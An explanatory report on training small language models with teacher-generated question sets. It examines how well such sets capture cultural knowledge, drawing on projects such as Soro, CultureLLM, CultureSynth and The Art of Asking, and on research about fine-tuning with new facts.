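# Fine-tuning on questions written by a language model, and the cultural knowledge such questions miss

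## Teacher models, student models and cultural questions

Developers often train a small language model on questions and answers that a larger model has written. The method is cheap and tends to raise scores on standard tests. Its results are harder to judge when the questions are about a culture (what people in a place eat, celebrate, find polite or take for granted), because much of that is never written down.

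*Soro* (Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2026) describes a project from Tajikistan that built two chatbots for tight budgets and weak internet connections, with a pilot in 100 schools. The team started from the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, a free Google model. The main obstacle was a lack of data, since the web has very few question-and-answer pairs in Tajik. The team therefore had another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 40,000 examples in Tajik on school subjects and cultural topics, using excerpts from Tajik textbooks, Wikipedia and notes on historical figures. Training the smaller chatbot on these examples took under 14 hours on one processor. Native speakers checked several hundred of the examples.

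In one-hour workshops for *CulturalTeaming* (2024), 45 people wrote 252 usable questions about 34 cultures, with an AI system helping them with the phrasing. If each person attended one session, they wrote between five and six questions an hour, and at that rate 40,000 questions would take about 7,000 hours. Ordinary questions would probably go faster, because the workshop questions had to be hard enough for a model to get wrong, but a small team still could not afford to pay people to write 40,000 of them.

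### Who writes the question and who writes the answer

In the Tajik project, Gemini is the teacher model, the stronger model that writes the training questions, the answers, or both. Soro is the student model, the smaller one that learns from what the teacher wrote. It learns through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on pairs of a question and a desired answer. A seed is what the teacher is given to write a question about, such as a concept, a survey item or a textbook passage. A generated question is any question that a language model wrote, whether from a source text or from its own knowledge.

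In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) write a training pair as (x, y), where x is the question and y is the answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to minimise the sum of −log p(y | x) over all pairs, where p(y | x) is the probability the student gives to the answer y after the question x. Developers can leave the wording of x out of that sum, so that the student practises only answering. The questions still determine which subjects it practises on.

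Either half can come from a person or a model, which makes four combinations.

People can write both the questions and the answers, as they did for the Aya Dataset, which Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Culture Funnel* as the work of a large multilingual community. People can also write the questions and have the teacher answer them, which *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) calls by an older name, "distillation". A model can also write questions for answers that already exist. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write an instruction for each of a set of human-written web documents, so that the document would be a good reply to it. Finally, the teacher can write both the questions and the answers, as Gemini did for Soro.

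For cultural material, it matters who writes the question and who writes the answer. If a local person asks and the teacher answers, the question is about something that somebody there cares about, but the teacher may get the facts wrong. If a model writes questions about a person's text, the facts come from that person, but the model selects what to ask, and the questions can't cover anything that nobody wrote down. If the teacher writes both the question and the answer, it determines the subject and the facts, except to the extent that a seed holds it to a source.

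A translated question keeps its original content, so a question about American accounting rules is still about America after translation into Swahili. An adapted question is a translated one in which a person or model has replaced the names, objects or customs with local ones.

### From Self-Instruct to 2026

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) was one of two projects that made the practice popular. The team wrote 175 example tasks by hand, showed them to GPT-3 eight at a time (later mixing in some of its own) and had it produce new ones. They discarded any new task worded too much like an existing one, and ended with about 52,000. They then trained GPT-3 on this output, so the same model was both teacher and student. Its score on a collection of unseen language tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, about a point short of a version that OpenAI had trained with human annotations. When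 a co-author checked 200 of the generated items, 92% of the instructions were sensible, but 58% of the answers were acceptable and only 54% of the items were sound in every part.

A few months later Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, gave the same 175 tasks to a stronger OpenAI model and got 52,000 pairs for less than $500. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on them cost less than $100. Five of the authors then compared student and teacher blind, and the student won 90 comparisons to the teacher's 89. The same announcement includes a small mistake by Alpaca, which gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The capital has been Dodoma since 1974. The comparison used tasks such as writing emails and using office software, so a student could match its teacher on those and still be unreliable on facts about Tanzania.

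By 2026, training a student model with a teacher model is routine. Miranda and colleagues call it "increasingly common" for languages other than English, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports it throughout the recipes of the year's leading models. Some students train on text the teacher has written, while others write their own text and the teacher grades every word. The datasets have also grown. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into billions of question-and-answer pairs, using some 18 million templates drawn from real users' queries. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) provides 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages and English. However, more than seven million of those are reasoning problems taken or translated from English datasets, and only about 374,000 are in the category made specifically from cultural material.

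Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, says that fine-tuning sets contain around a million prompts and that finding good prompts is often the hardest part. He also thinks the technique now contributes less to a finished model than it used to, because the big labs do much more reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for its own attempts). The Soro team used no reinforcement learning. For a group of its size, a teacher model's text is still most of the material available for training a chatbot's manners and answers.

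### What "cultural" covers

A question is culturally grounded if the answer depends on what members of a culture know, do or value, so that an outsider with good general knowledge would often get it wrong. A question about the capital of Tanzania hardly qualifies, because the answer is in any atlas. Beyond that, the meaning of "culture" varies. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 test sets and found four ideas of culture in them: knowledge, preference, social dynamics and bias.

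Knowledge here means the facts, foods, holidays and symbols that a person can recall. A typical question from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", with a country's name replacing "your country".

Preference covers shared moral, social and political attitudes, which researchers usually take from surveys. In an example from Sahu and colleagues, a British user who hated the Brexit vote asks the model what it thinks. The question has no factually correct answer, so a reply can only be more or less consistent with views that people in Britain hold.

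Social dynamics is about how people act in a given situation and company. In an example from *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), a guest called Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he liked the food. The question is whether this was acceptable. Under the norm the paper uses for Egypt, it was not, because a guest should leave a little food as a sign of abundance.

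Bias concerns stereotypes about groups. In one example, Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh both arrive at a courthouse for a hearing, and the model is asked which of them abstains from drugs. The story doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks either woman is relying on her name.

The boundaries between the four classes are not firm. AlKhamissi and colleagues put the dinner-party questions under preference, while Sahu and colleagues, using the same scheme, put them under dynamics. When Sahu and colleagues had people sort training prompts by these classes, agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their counts, which come from a model doing the same sorting, are approximate because agreement was this low. The model labelled 68% of the Aya Dataset's prompts as having cultural content, compared with 12% of those in Dolci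 Instruct, a recent and partly machine-written fine-tuning set, and that gap is wide enough to remain even if many prompts were mislabelled.

The scheme is still useful because the training sets and tests are so uneven in what they cover. Most of the cultural material found in the training sets was plain knowledge or passing mentions, and the well-known tests emphasize knowledge and preference. A student model could get much better at answering questions about snacks without improving on questions about dinner parties, and many of the usual tests would not detect the difference.

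### Speaking a language and knowing a culture

A model that writes good Tajik may still know little about Tajikistan. Myung and colleagues asked the same everyday questions in Korean about South Korea and about North Korea, and the scores of GPT-4, the best model they tested in 2024, differed by 31.63 percentage points. They had very few North Korean annotators, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. For Spain and Mexico, which also share a language, the gap was 4.35 points.

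Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, separate the two abilities more carefully. They tested models on exam questions from 86 countries, asking each question in its original language and in English. They divided the questions about particular places into those whose answers are in any major English reference work and those whose answers are mostly in local or specialised sources, such as questions about folk instruments or home cooking. When the questions were in their original languages, four commercial models averaged 14.5 points lower on the local facts than on the well-documented ones. GPT-5.5, for instance, scored 86.1% on the well-documented facts and 72.5% on the local ones.

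GPT-5.5 did worse when asked in English, dropping to 63.4% on the local facts, so trouble with the languages cannot be the main reason it missed them. Most of the smaller open-weight models did better in English on questions about places, which suggests that language is a good part of the problem for them. However, GPT-5.5 also sorted and translated the questions. Its labels matched human ones on only 76% of a sample, and any poor translation of a local term would also lower the English scores.

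On about 14% of the questions about places, the whole group of models did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the largest shares of these questions. A fluent teacher model is not much help with such facts, because it probably hasn't learned them.

### The tests that recur

A cultural benchmark is a fixed set of test questions meant to measure knowledge of cultures or fit with their norms. Five come up again and again in work on generated questions:

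- BLEnD: 500 everyday questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, which Myung and colleagues had people from 16 countries or regions answer, in 13 languages.
- CulturalBench: 1,696 multiple-choice questions on 45 countries and regions, by Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalBench*, each checked by five people from the place; the Hard version splits every question into four true-or-false judgements and gives credit only if all four are right.
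- NormAd: 2,633 short scenes of etiquette from 75 countries, by Rao and colleagues, for a model to judge acceptable, unacceptable or neutral.
- INCLUDE: 197,243 questions that Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, gathered untranslated from local exams in 44 languages and 52 countries; INCLUDE-2.0 is its successor.
- Global-MMLU: an English-language exam collection, MMLU, which Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, put into 42 languages, with labels on a subset for whether a question needs cultural knowledge.

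Cultural tests differ in who wrote their questions. Strictly, a human-written question is one that a person wrote without a model drafting it, and for cultural questions that person would normally belong to the culture. NormAd does not meet that standard because GPT-4 Turbo wrote its scenes, using norms from an Australian reference work called the Cultural Atlas. CulturalBench is a mixed case, in which people supplied situations from their own lives, an AI helper turned these into questions, and the people could then edit the questions. A test in many languages can still be about one place. In the sample of MMLU questions that Singh and colleagues had people label, 28% needed cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, and 86.5% of the culture labels were Western. A student model could therefore score higher on the Yoruba version of MMLU by learning more about the United States.

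Soro beat Gemma 3 models of the same size on Tajik tests that its makers put together. Some of that gain may come from the 1.9 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of Tajik text on which they trained it before using any of Gemini's questions. Native speakers checked those questions for correct facts, natural Tajik, the right classroom tone and stray material from the sources, but not for whether people in Tajikistan would think to ask them. A higher score therefore leaves open whether a student model trained on generated questions has learned the culture.

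## How a strong model writes a training set of questions

To have a teacher model write a training set, a developer must choose seeds, prompt the teacher for questions, obtain answers, filter the results, remove duplicates and format what remains. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes all of these steps in a project at a physics institute near Bucharest, which built a family of small Romanian models from scratch.

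### The steps in order

Rotaru's seeds are meant to reflect what Romanians write about online. They come from web addresses, which often contain a page's title with hyphens between the words. Rotaru went through about 500,000 such titles from a crawl of Romanian pages and favoured the longer ones, because the short ones were mostly codes and fragments. A small Gemma model then removed titles that named no recognisable subject. A hash check removed repeats by reducing each title to a short code and dropping any title whose code had already come up. About 100,000 seeds remained. A typical one is "dreptul la concediu de odihna", the right to paid annual leave.

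The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. It expanded each seed into a few sentences, and then into an article of about 2,500 characters. It wrote both the user's question and the answer from these texts, mostly using the short text for open-ended questions and the long one for questions about a passage. Rotaru added some examples without seeds, such as simple arithmetic and nonsensical requests. The final set had 178,502 entries containing about 400,000 questions and answers.

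Formatting affected how the students behaved. If an early version began a conversation with a short factual answer, it kept giving short answers even when the user later asked for a long text. Rotaru therefore put different kinds of request into the same conversation and alternated the categories in the training file. No controlled test checked whether this helped. Each finished example was a whole conversation of at most 2,048 tokens, and training made about two passes through the file.

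Generating questions from a list of concepts, as Rotaru did, takes little besides computing, but it controls almost nothing except the subject. Rotaru describes the result as Romanian in its topics but "model-generated in what it says", and nobody checked the facts. Even the questions about a passage are less reliable than they seem, because the teacher wrote the passage too. If it put the wrong number of days of leave into an article, an answer that matched the article would also be wrong.

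Rotaru also left the choice of questions on each subject to the teacher model and set no quotas. The entries included 10,656 pieces of personal advice about relationships but very little on economics and finance. Other projects choose their concepts differently. In *C-Mining* (2026), for example, a program picks the concepts and a model turns them into multiple-choice, judgement and open-ended items. The teacher model still has to supply any details the concept doesn't include.

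### Translating and adapting English questions

Translation needs no seeds, because the questions already exist. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) describes machine translation of English training sets as a common way to cover new languages at scale. The main expense is running the translator.

*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) translated Alpaca's questions and several other public sets because there is so little digital text in Wolof, a language of Senegal. Two native speakers rated 50 sentences for faithful meaning and good Wolof. Like the native speakers' checks for Soro, these ratings don't show whether local people would ask the questions. The paper does not treat the translations as a substitute for native text.

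Some questions no longer work after translation. An exercise in correcting English grammar makes no sense if the translator has already corrected the grammar, and a request for a rhyme may come with an answer that no longer rhymes. In EuroAlpaca's pipeline, a model first determines whether an example can be machine-translated and which parts must stay unchanged. Local terms can also be mistranslated. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) gives the example of *misto quente*, a Brazilian ham-and-cheese toastie, which comes out in English as "hot mix".

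Even a perfect translation keeps its foreign subject matter, so a model trained on it may lack knowledge that native speakers of the target language commonly have. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) raises this limitation but does not measure it.

Adaptation is supposed to fix this by replacing the foreign details. In the simplest version, from *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025), a script fills marked blanks in English maths problems with local names and foods and leaves everything else unchanged. A language model can make freer changes, but this takes one more request per question.

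*Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) examined what models do with that freedom. The researchers gave 60 maths problems to Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and told each model to act as a primary school teacher in India, Pakistan or Italy and adapt the problems for local pupils. This produced 1,260 adapted problems across seven languages. The researchers then traced what happened to 6,489 names, foods, places and other details in them.

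The models nearly always changed people's names and currencies. They left "third-graders" unchanged, although schools in the three countries name their classes differently. In Urdu and Sindhi, an Easter egg hunt became an egg-finding competition at Eid, which is not an Eid custom. When the pupils were Bengali speakers in India, the models used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 mentions of currency. The adapted problems were also less varied than the English ones for every combination of language and model, mostly because the models reused the same few names. This loss of variety is harder to notice than a wrong currency, since each problem looks fine on its own. These were models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

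Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, adapted examples for training a safety filter. They had a model rewrite the English text for the target culture before translating it with Google Translate, because open models handled English better. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. They noticed that the rewriting model sometimes returned a text unchanged or made only superficial edits.

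A subtler problem arises when people adapt questions to another culture, because the details they add may not affect the answer. For the *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), translators put Estonian places, foods and animals into 53 items of an English reasoning test. Some of these items require knowledge of the Estonian detail, while others can be answered without it. Training questions can have the same problem. If three children share 12 dumplings equally, each gets four whatever the dumplings are called, and a student model learns nothing about dumplings.

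### Rewording survey questions

Unlike translation and concept lists, surveys provide answers from local people. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) made early use of such answers. It took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, migration and politics, and kept the answers that people in each culture had given. GPT-4 only reworded the questions.

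In the first stage, GPT-4 wrote several sentences with the same meaning as each survey question, and a program kept five that were close enough to the original. In the second, the program marked words that could change, GPT-4 suggested synonyms, and each of the five sentences yielded two finished questions. The 50 survey questions therefore produced 500 generated questions per culture (50 × 5 × 2). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on them cost about $6.

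The program measured closeness by turning each sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding) and calculating the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. It accepted any rewording that scored above 0.8. One survey item is about making one's parents proud. The accepted rewordings that the team prints include a sentence about a goal to "bring vanity to my parents", so a respondent's answer about pride became the correct answer to a question about vanity.

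The CultureLLM team had 50 people with a strong background in English compare 100 rewordings with their originals. They rated sameness of meaning at 4.60 out of 5 on average. The team did not ask anyone whether the 50 survey items cover what someone in Jordan or Korea would want to discuss with a chatbot. Rewording the items cannot add new subjects. When the team doubled the number of generated questions to 1,000, scores fell.

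The fine-tuned models beat plain GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on 59 test sets, mostly for spotting offensive language and similar content, but later work has made this result harder to interpret. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train newer models separately for ten cultures. The Llama models they examined most closely showed no tendency to do best on tests for the culture they were trained on, though a model trained on Korean answers, for example, should do best on Korean tests. Those models also gave fewer unusable replies after training, so part of any gain came from following instructions better.

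People from the same culture also answer survey questions differently, and a single "correct" answer hides this variation. CultureLLM gives each culture one answer per question, and its Arabic answers are averages over Jordan and Iraq. Training on individual answers does not fully solve the problem. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained models on individual responses from 12 countries. The most accurate model matched a respondent's exact answer 57.9% of the time, up from 49.7% before this training, but its answers had only half the spread of the real ones overall and 11% of it for Nigeria.

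### Generating from a passage

When the teacher works from a passage it didn't write, a checker can compare the answer with the source. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large question set built this way in Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. The set is meant mainly as a test, though developers could use part of it for fine-tuning. The method would be the same for a training set.

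The team first built a taxonomy by merging five library classification systems, including the Dewey Decimal system and its Chinese and Japanese counterparts. It has 12 primary topics, such as law, religion and the arts, and 130 secondary ones. These library categories cover culture unevenly, with 16 headings for literature and one for food and drink. GPT-4 then added more than 300 narrower topics and, on average, over 1,000 keywords for each language. The team had it answer "from a local's perspective", so it was guessing which subjects matter to locals.

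For each keyword the process had four steps:

1. A program fetched pages in English and the target language from sources such as Wikipedia. A model threw out pages that had nothing to do with the keyword or contained nothing cultural.
2. A model extracted up to three points of knowledge from each remaining page. Where the page was about differences between countries, it also noted how things are elsewhere. If the page didn't cover that, the model described the United States from its own knowledge.
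3. A model wrote a question in the target language for each point, without naming any country.
4. A model in the role of a local expert wrote a detailed answer based on the extracted point.

This produced 19,360 pairs of questions and answers. Two native speakers per language then checked a random sample of 120 pairs. They found 95.8% of the questions clear and 98.8% of the answers good. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the annotators judged the answers against Wikipedia, the source of the answers.

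On average, the native speakers accepted 83.9% of the questions as culturally relevant (the figure in the paper's introduction is 83.5%). The acceptance rate was 95% for Spanish but only 67% for Korean, and the two French annotators' rates differed by more than 12 points. A question passed if its answer differs between cultures or if it contains something specific to a culture, such as a regional tradition.

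This is a generous test. "In what year did UNESCO list the Korean custom of making kimchi together?" passes because it mentions a tradition, although anyone can look up the year and few Koreans would care. "What is a good time for dinner?" also passes, because the answer varies with local habits. A question is culturally grounded if an outsider would probably get the answer wrong, but the test doesn't check this, or whether a local would ever ask the question. The 84% is therefore closer to an upper bound on the share of grounded questions than to an estimate of it.

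The team then verified 4,149 pairs by hand for the public test. It did not check the other 15,211 this way, and if the sample is representative, about one in six of them is not culturally relevant even by this standard. Annotation cost between $0.57 and $1.71 per pair, depending on the language, so checking all 19,360 would have cost roughly $11,000 to $33,000. That is much more than the $6 for CultureLLM, but a funded project could afford it.

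When a model writes questions from a passage, it gets the facts right if the passage is right, but the questions tend to cover only what an encyclopedia explains. Questions that leave out the country's name can also be ambiguous. For example, a question in Spanish about wedding customs might have one answer in Madrid and another in Lima.

### What to tell the teacher

The wording of the prompt can push a teacher away from encyclopedia questions. One of the better prompts comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the team needed questions that would reveal whether such scores reflect cultural knowledge. For the part on everyday knowledge they gave GPT-4o facts from the Cultural Atlas and a second collection called MANGO, with instructions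 that come to this:

- Write a question that people who know the culture will find easy and obvious, and that people who don't know it are likely to get wrong.
- Make sure that the source states the answer outright, so that nobody has to infer it.
- Keep to the given topic and subtopic.
- Ask for an explanation or description, never a yes, a no or a choice between options.
- Word the question clearly and naturally, and vary the phrasing from one question to the next.
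- Return the exact words of the source that contain the answer, along with a score from 1 to 10 for the question's quality.

The first instruction is the most valuable because it describes a culturally grounded question almost exactly. The second and the last make the answer checkable. Making sure the teacher follows the first is harder. Even the prompt's own example question is about what to do before entering a Japanese home, and many people who have never been to Japan know to take off their shoes.

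The team partly dealt with this by deleting questions that two older, weak models both got right. That removes easy questions, but a question that is hard for a weak model isn't necessarily easy for a local. After GPT-4o translated the questions, three students supervised by two professional translators checked and reworded them, searching the web to verify facts and translating the text back into English to look for errors. Their job was to make the questions correct and natural, and the two collections and the earlier filters had already determined the subjects.

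### What the filters test

Few training sets get that much human attention. Most rely on automatic filters, and the usual ones each make a fairly simple comparison.

| Filter | What it compares | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | The text with typical text in each language | Output in the wrong language |
| Back-translation similarity | The English original with a version translated out and back | Changes of meaning |
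| Keyword presence | The question or answer with the seed | Text that has wandered off the subject |
| Duplicate removal | Each question with all the others | Copies and, in some versions, close rewordings |
| Model judge | The question or answer with a scoring guide | Clumsy wording, poor translation, unsupported claims |

A back-translation filter can work properly and still be no help with culture. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), researchers translated 600 English questions about relationships and work into 12 languages. They translated each candidate translation back into English four times and measured how close the results were to the original. Of the five closest candidates, they kept the one whose back-translations varied least. This suited their purpose because they had already removed questions tied to a particular country and wanted the same question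 in every language. In a cultural training set, the same filter would favour the wrong questions. The score would drop if a translator changed a problem with a landlord into a problem with a mother-in-law because that quarrel is more common locally.

A hash check for duplicate questions finds only exact copies. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) used one to confirm that no training example repeated a test question word for word, but a test question with a single word changed would have passed. Comparing embeddings also catches rewordings, but it can make two villages' versions of a custom look like the same question.

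A model judge is more flexible, and developers could ask it whether locals would find a question apt, but they usually ask it to rate other qualities. Joshi and colleagues had a judge rate translations for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and set the pass mark at 3.5 out of 5 so that few examples would fail. A judge rating aptness would have to rely on what it had learned about the place from text, much as the teacher does. Chitale and colleagues found that model judges have limits in culturally nuanced settings, and they consider the standard checks of fluency, correctness and diversity often inadequate for such data.

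These filters test a question's form or its fidelity to a source, but not whether people in the place would find it worth asking. *The Art of Asking* (2025), which used a model to rewrite translated prompts and filtered the results by language, says native speakers should ideally look at samples. Their review would test whether the questions are worth asking if they were asked about more than grammar.

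### One question from seed to training pair

Suppose a developer wants questions about Romania and picks the seed *mărțișor*, a small charm on a string. A program finds a passage with four facts in it. People exchange the charms on 1 March. The string is red and white. Many people wear it for a while and then tie it to a tree. Men customarily give the charms to women, except in the north-eastern region of Moldavia, where women give them to men.

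A model confirms that the passage is about the keyword and specific to Romania. It then extracts three points, each beginning with "In Romania", as in CultureSynth: men give women a mărțișor on 1 March, the string is red and white, and people later tie it to a tree.

Local detail is lost at this step. The passage contained the Moldavian custom, but there was room for only three points about the country, and the custom was an exception in one region. The teacher writes from the extracted points, so no later step restores the custom.

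The teacher writes a question from the first point: "I'm a man starting a job in a new office. What should I do on 1 March?" It answers, "Bring each of your female colleagues a mărțișor, a small charm on a red and white string." Both the question and the answer are in good Romanian. The answer contains the keyword, no other question in the set is similar, and a model judge that compares the answer with the extracted point gives it full marks. The developer stores the question and answer as a training pair.

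In Iași, the largest city of Romanian Moldavia, the new employee would receive the charms. If the extraction step had kept this exception, the teacher might have written a second question about an office in Iași. That question would have shared nearly all its words with the first, so a strict duplicate filter could have deleted it.

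## What the smaller model learns from generated questions

The pair about the mărțișor now goes into a training file with thousands of others. During fine-tuning the student reads each question and tries to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. Written out token by token, the loss that training reduces is:

L(θ) = − Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

As before, x is the question and y the answer. θ stands for the student's parameters, y_t is the answer's token in position t, and y_<t is the part before it. A correct token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student gives it 0.01. A student that already writes good Romanian will predict most of "Bring each of your female colleagues a mărțișor" fairly well, though it may give the name of the charm a low probability. But that name appears in only a few answers, while the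 polite tone, the usual length and the habit of answering directly appear in nearly all of them, so the student practises these far more often than any single fact.

The loss measures only agreement with the teacher, so the smaller model lowers its loss by repeating the teacher's advice about female colleagues, even though that advice is wrong for a man in Iași.

*The Art of Asking*, the project that rewrote translated prompts, describes the distribution of training data as P(x) · P_teacher(y | x). The first factor is how often each kind of question appears, and the second is the distribution of the teacher's answers. A better teacher improves only the second. If no questions are about funerals, P(x) is zero for funerals, and even a perfect teacher adds no answers about them. The student can still improve on subjects the questions don't cover, because the same parameters produce all its answers,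 but this makes the cause of any improvement hard to trace.

Updating every parameter takes a lot of memory, so small teams often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α sets the strength of the correction. The loss is the same as before. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. Recent cultural projects have used ranks from 16 to 256. For a matrix of this size, that means training between 131,072 and about 2.1 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W itself.

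### Format, access and new facts

Suppose a student model gets the question about 1 March wrong before training and right afterwards. It may have learned to answer in the form the test expects, with a short phrase instead of a rambling continuation. It may have become better at producing something it had already learned from Romanian web pages. Or it may have learned about the mărțișor for the first time. The score rises by the same amount in all three cases, but the model has gained new information about Romania only in the third.

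In 2023, Alpaca matched its teacher in blind comparisons but got the capital of Tanzania wrong, an early hint that doing well in such comparisons doesn't guarantee factual accuracy. The following year, Zorik Gekhman and others ran a controlled experiment on fine-tuning with new facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues rebuilt that experiment with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

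The researchers used simple questions made from Wikipedia, such as "What is the capital of France?". Before training, they asked the model each question several times with different examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did, and dropped the rest. The training set had 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. They kept another group of known facts out of training to check whether the model was forgetting what it already knew.

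Most of the reported figures are for a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first one or two passes through the data, it learned the format and answered nearly all the known questions correctly, and its score on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It learned the unknown facts later. By the end it had learned about 95% of them, but its score on the held-out facts had dropped to 78%. When the team left the unknown facts out of training, the held-out score stayed near 96%, so fine-tuning on its own did not cause the forgetting.

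Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, but slowly and with drawbacks. Chatbots are usually fine-tuned for only two or three passes over the data, which is about when the model was starting to learn the new facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes fine-tuning as poorly suited to adding new knowledge, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a new association reliably and the fine-tuning stage is comparatively small. This is a problem for the long tail, the many practices and facts that each appear rarely in written text. A generated set may contain forty pairs about kimchi, which the student probably knew about already, and one about a village custom, which will appear only two or three times in the whole training run.

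In some of the same experiments, the model learned the format but almost no new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which carry information between words, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts but still answered about 95% of the known questions and 93% of the held-out ones.

They then fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca and tested it on factual questions kept out of training. The model answered 82% correctly before fine-tuning, 86% after attention-only training, and 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Attention-only training had added hardly any facts in the first experiment, so the four-point gain probably comes from better access to facts the model already had.

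How much the model forgets depends on what the new facts resemble. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new entries had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million of them. New cultural facts probably cause a lot of forgetting, since a new festival or dish usually resembles several that the model already knows. This is a guess, because the experiment did not include customs.

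Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop in the held-out score from 15 points to about 2. They saved a copy of the model after one pass on known facts, then added a penalty to the loss whenever the student's predictions drifted from that copy's. The student still learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA did not give the same protection at any rank they tried.

Even training on values can affect a model's factual knowledge. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained Llama models on survey answers from one culture at a time, the models' scores on the MMLU exams varied with the culture and language of the data. Ideally, training a model on Koreans' attitudes toward religion would not change how well it answers chemistry questions.

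### Changing only the questions

Most projects change the questions and the answers together, so it is impossible to tell which change helped. *The Art of Asking* is unusual because only the questions differ by design. The team took 187,000 English prompts from real users, drew a separate 10,000 for each of 12 languages (German, Spanish, Czech, Ukrainian, Greek, Hungarian, Slovak, Croatian, Lithuanian, Latvian, Basque and Welsh), and used a translation model to translate each set into its language.

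Gemma 3 27B then rewrote the translated prompts to make the phrasing more idiomatic, producing a version the team calls naturalised. It made two more versions from the naturalised prompts. In one, it adapted references that would seem out of place to a local reader. In the other, it made the task harder by adding requirements, without any instruction to make it more local. The same Gemma model was the teacher for every version and answered all the prompts with no special instructions, so only the prompts and the resulting answers differed.

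The student was the base version of Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. It trained for two passes on each mixture. The mixtures had about 590,000 examples each, including a lot of other instruction data, mostly in English. The paper reports that 48% of prompts were rewritten, but its counts by language add up to about 111,000 culturally adapted examples, roughly a fifth of a mixture.

| Prompts used in training | Global-MMLU (%) | INCLUDE (%) | Maths test (%) |
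|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5 | 47.0 | 56.2 |
| Naturalised | 53.1 | 46.9 | 56.5 |
| Culturally adapted | 57.9 | 50.8 | 66.0 |
| Made harder | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 |
| Half adapted, half harder | 57.2 | 51.8 | 67.3 |

These differences are large for a change to so few prompts. When GPT-4.1 compared answers to difficult user requests, the student trained on culturally adapted prompts beat the one trained on translations 65.7% of the time. Idiomatic phrasing alone did little to raise exam scores, so the benefit came from changing the content of the prompts.

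The team takes the exam results as evidence that cultural grounding helps a model retrieve cultural knowledge, mainly because cultural adaptation improved Global-MMLU scores more on questions that annotators had marked as culturally sensitive. The score on those questions rose from 60.5% to 67.0%, compared with a rise from 67.7% to 70.0% on the others.

However, the harder prompts reached 66.6% on the sensitive questions. Each category has 200 questions, so the gap between 67.0% and 66.6% is less than one question. On INCLUDE's culture questions, the harder prompts reached 58.1%, compared with 56.8% for the adapted prompts and 52.4% for the translated ones. Cultural adaptation raised scores more on INCLUDE's science and technology questions (7.2 points) than on its culture questions (4.4 points).

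The gains also depend on the baseline. The adapted and harder prompts were both made from naturalised ones, and the student trained on naturalised prompts already scored 63.5% on the sensitive questions. Compared with that student, cultural adaptation added 3.5 points on sensitive questions and 2.4 on the rest, while harder prompts added 3.1 and 3.2. With so few questions, these gains are too close to show that cultural adaptation has a special effect on sensitive questions.

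The English results are harder still to explain by cultural content. English was not one of the 12 languages, so the team adapted no English prompts. But with cultural adaptation, the student's score on the English version of Global-MMLU rose by 6 points, more than in Czech, German, Greek, Lithuanian or Ukrainian, and its English score on the maths test rose by 9.5 points. Adapting prompts for Lithuanian readers, for example, can't have taught the student much about American law or arithmetic.

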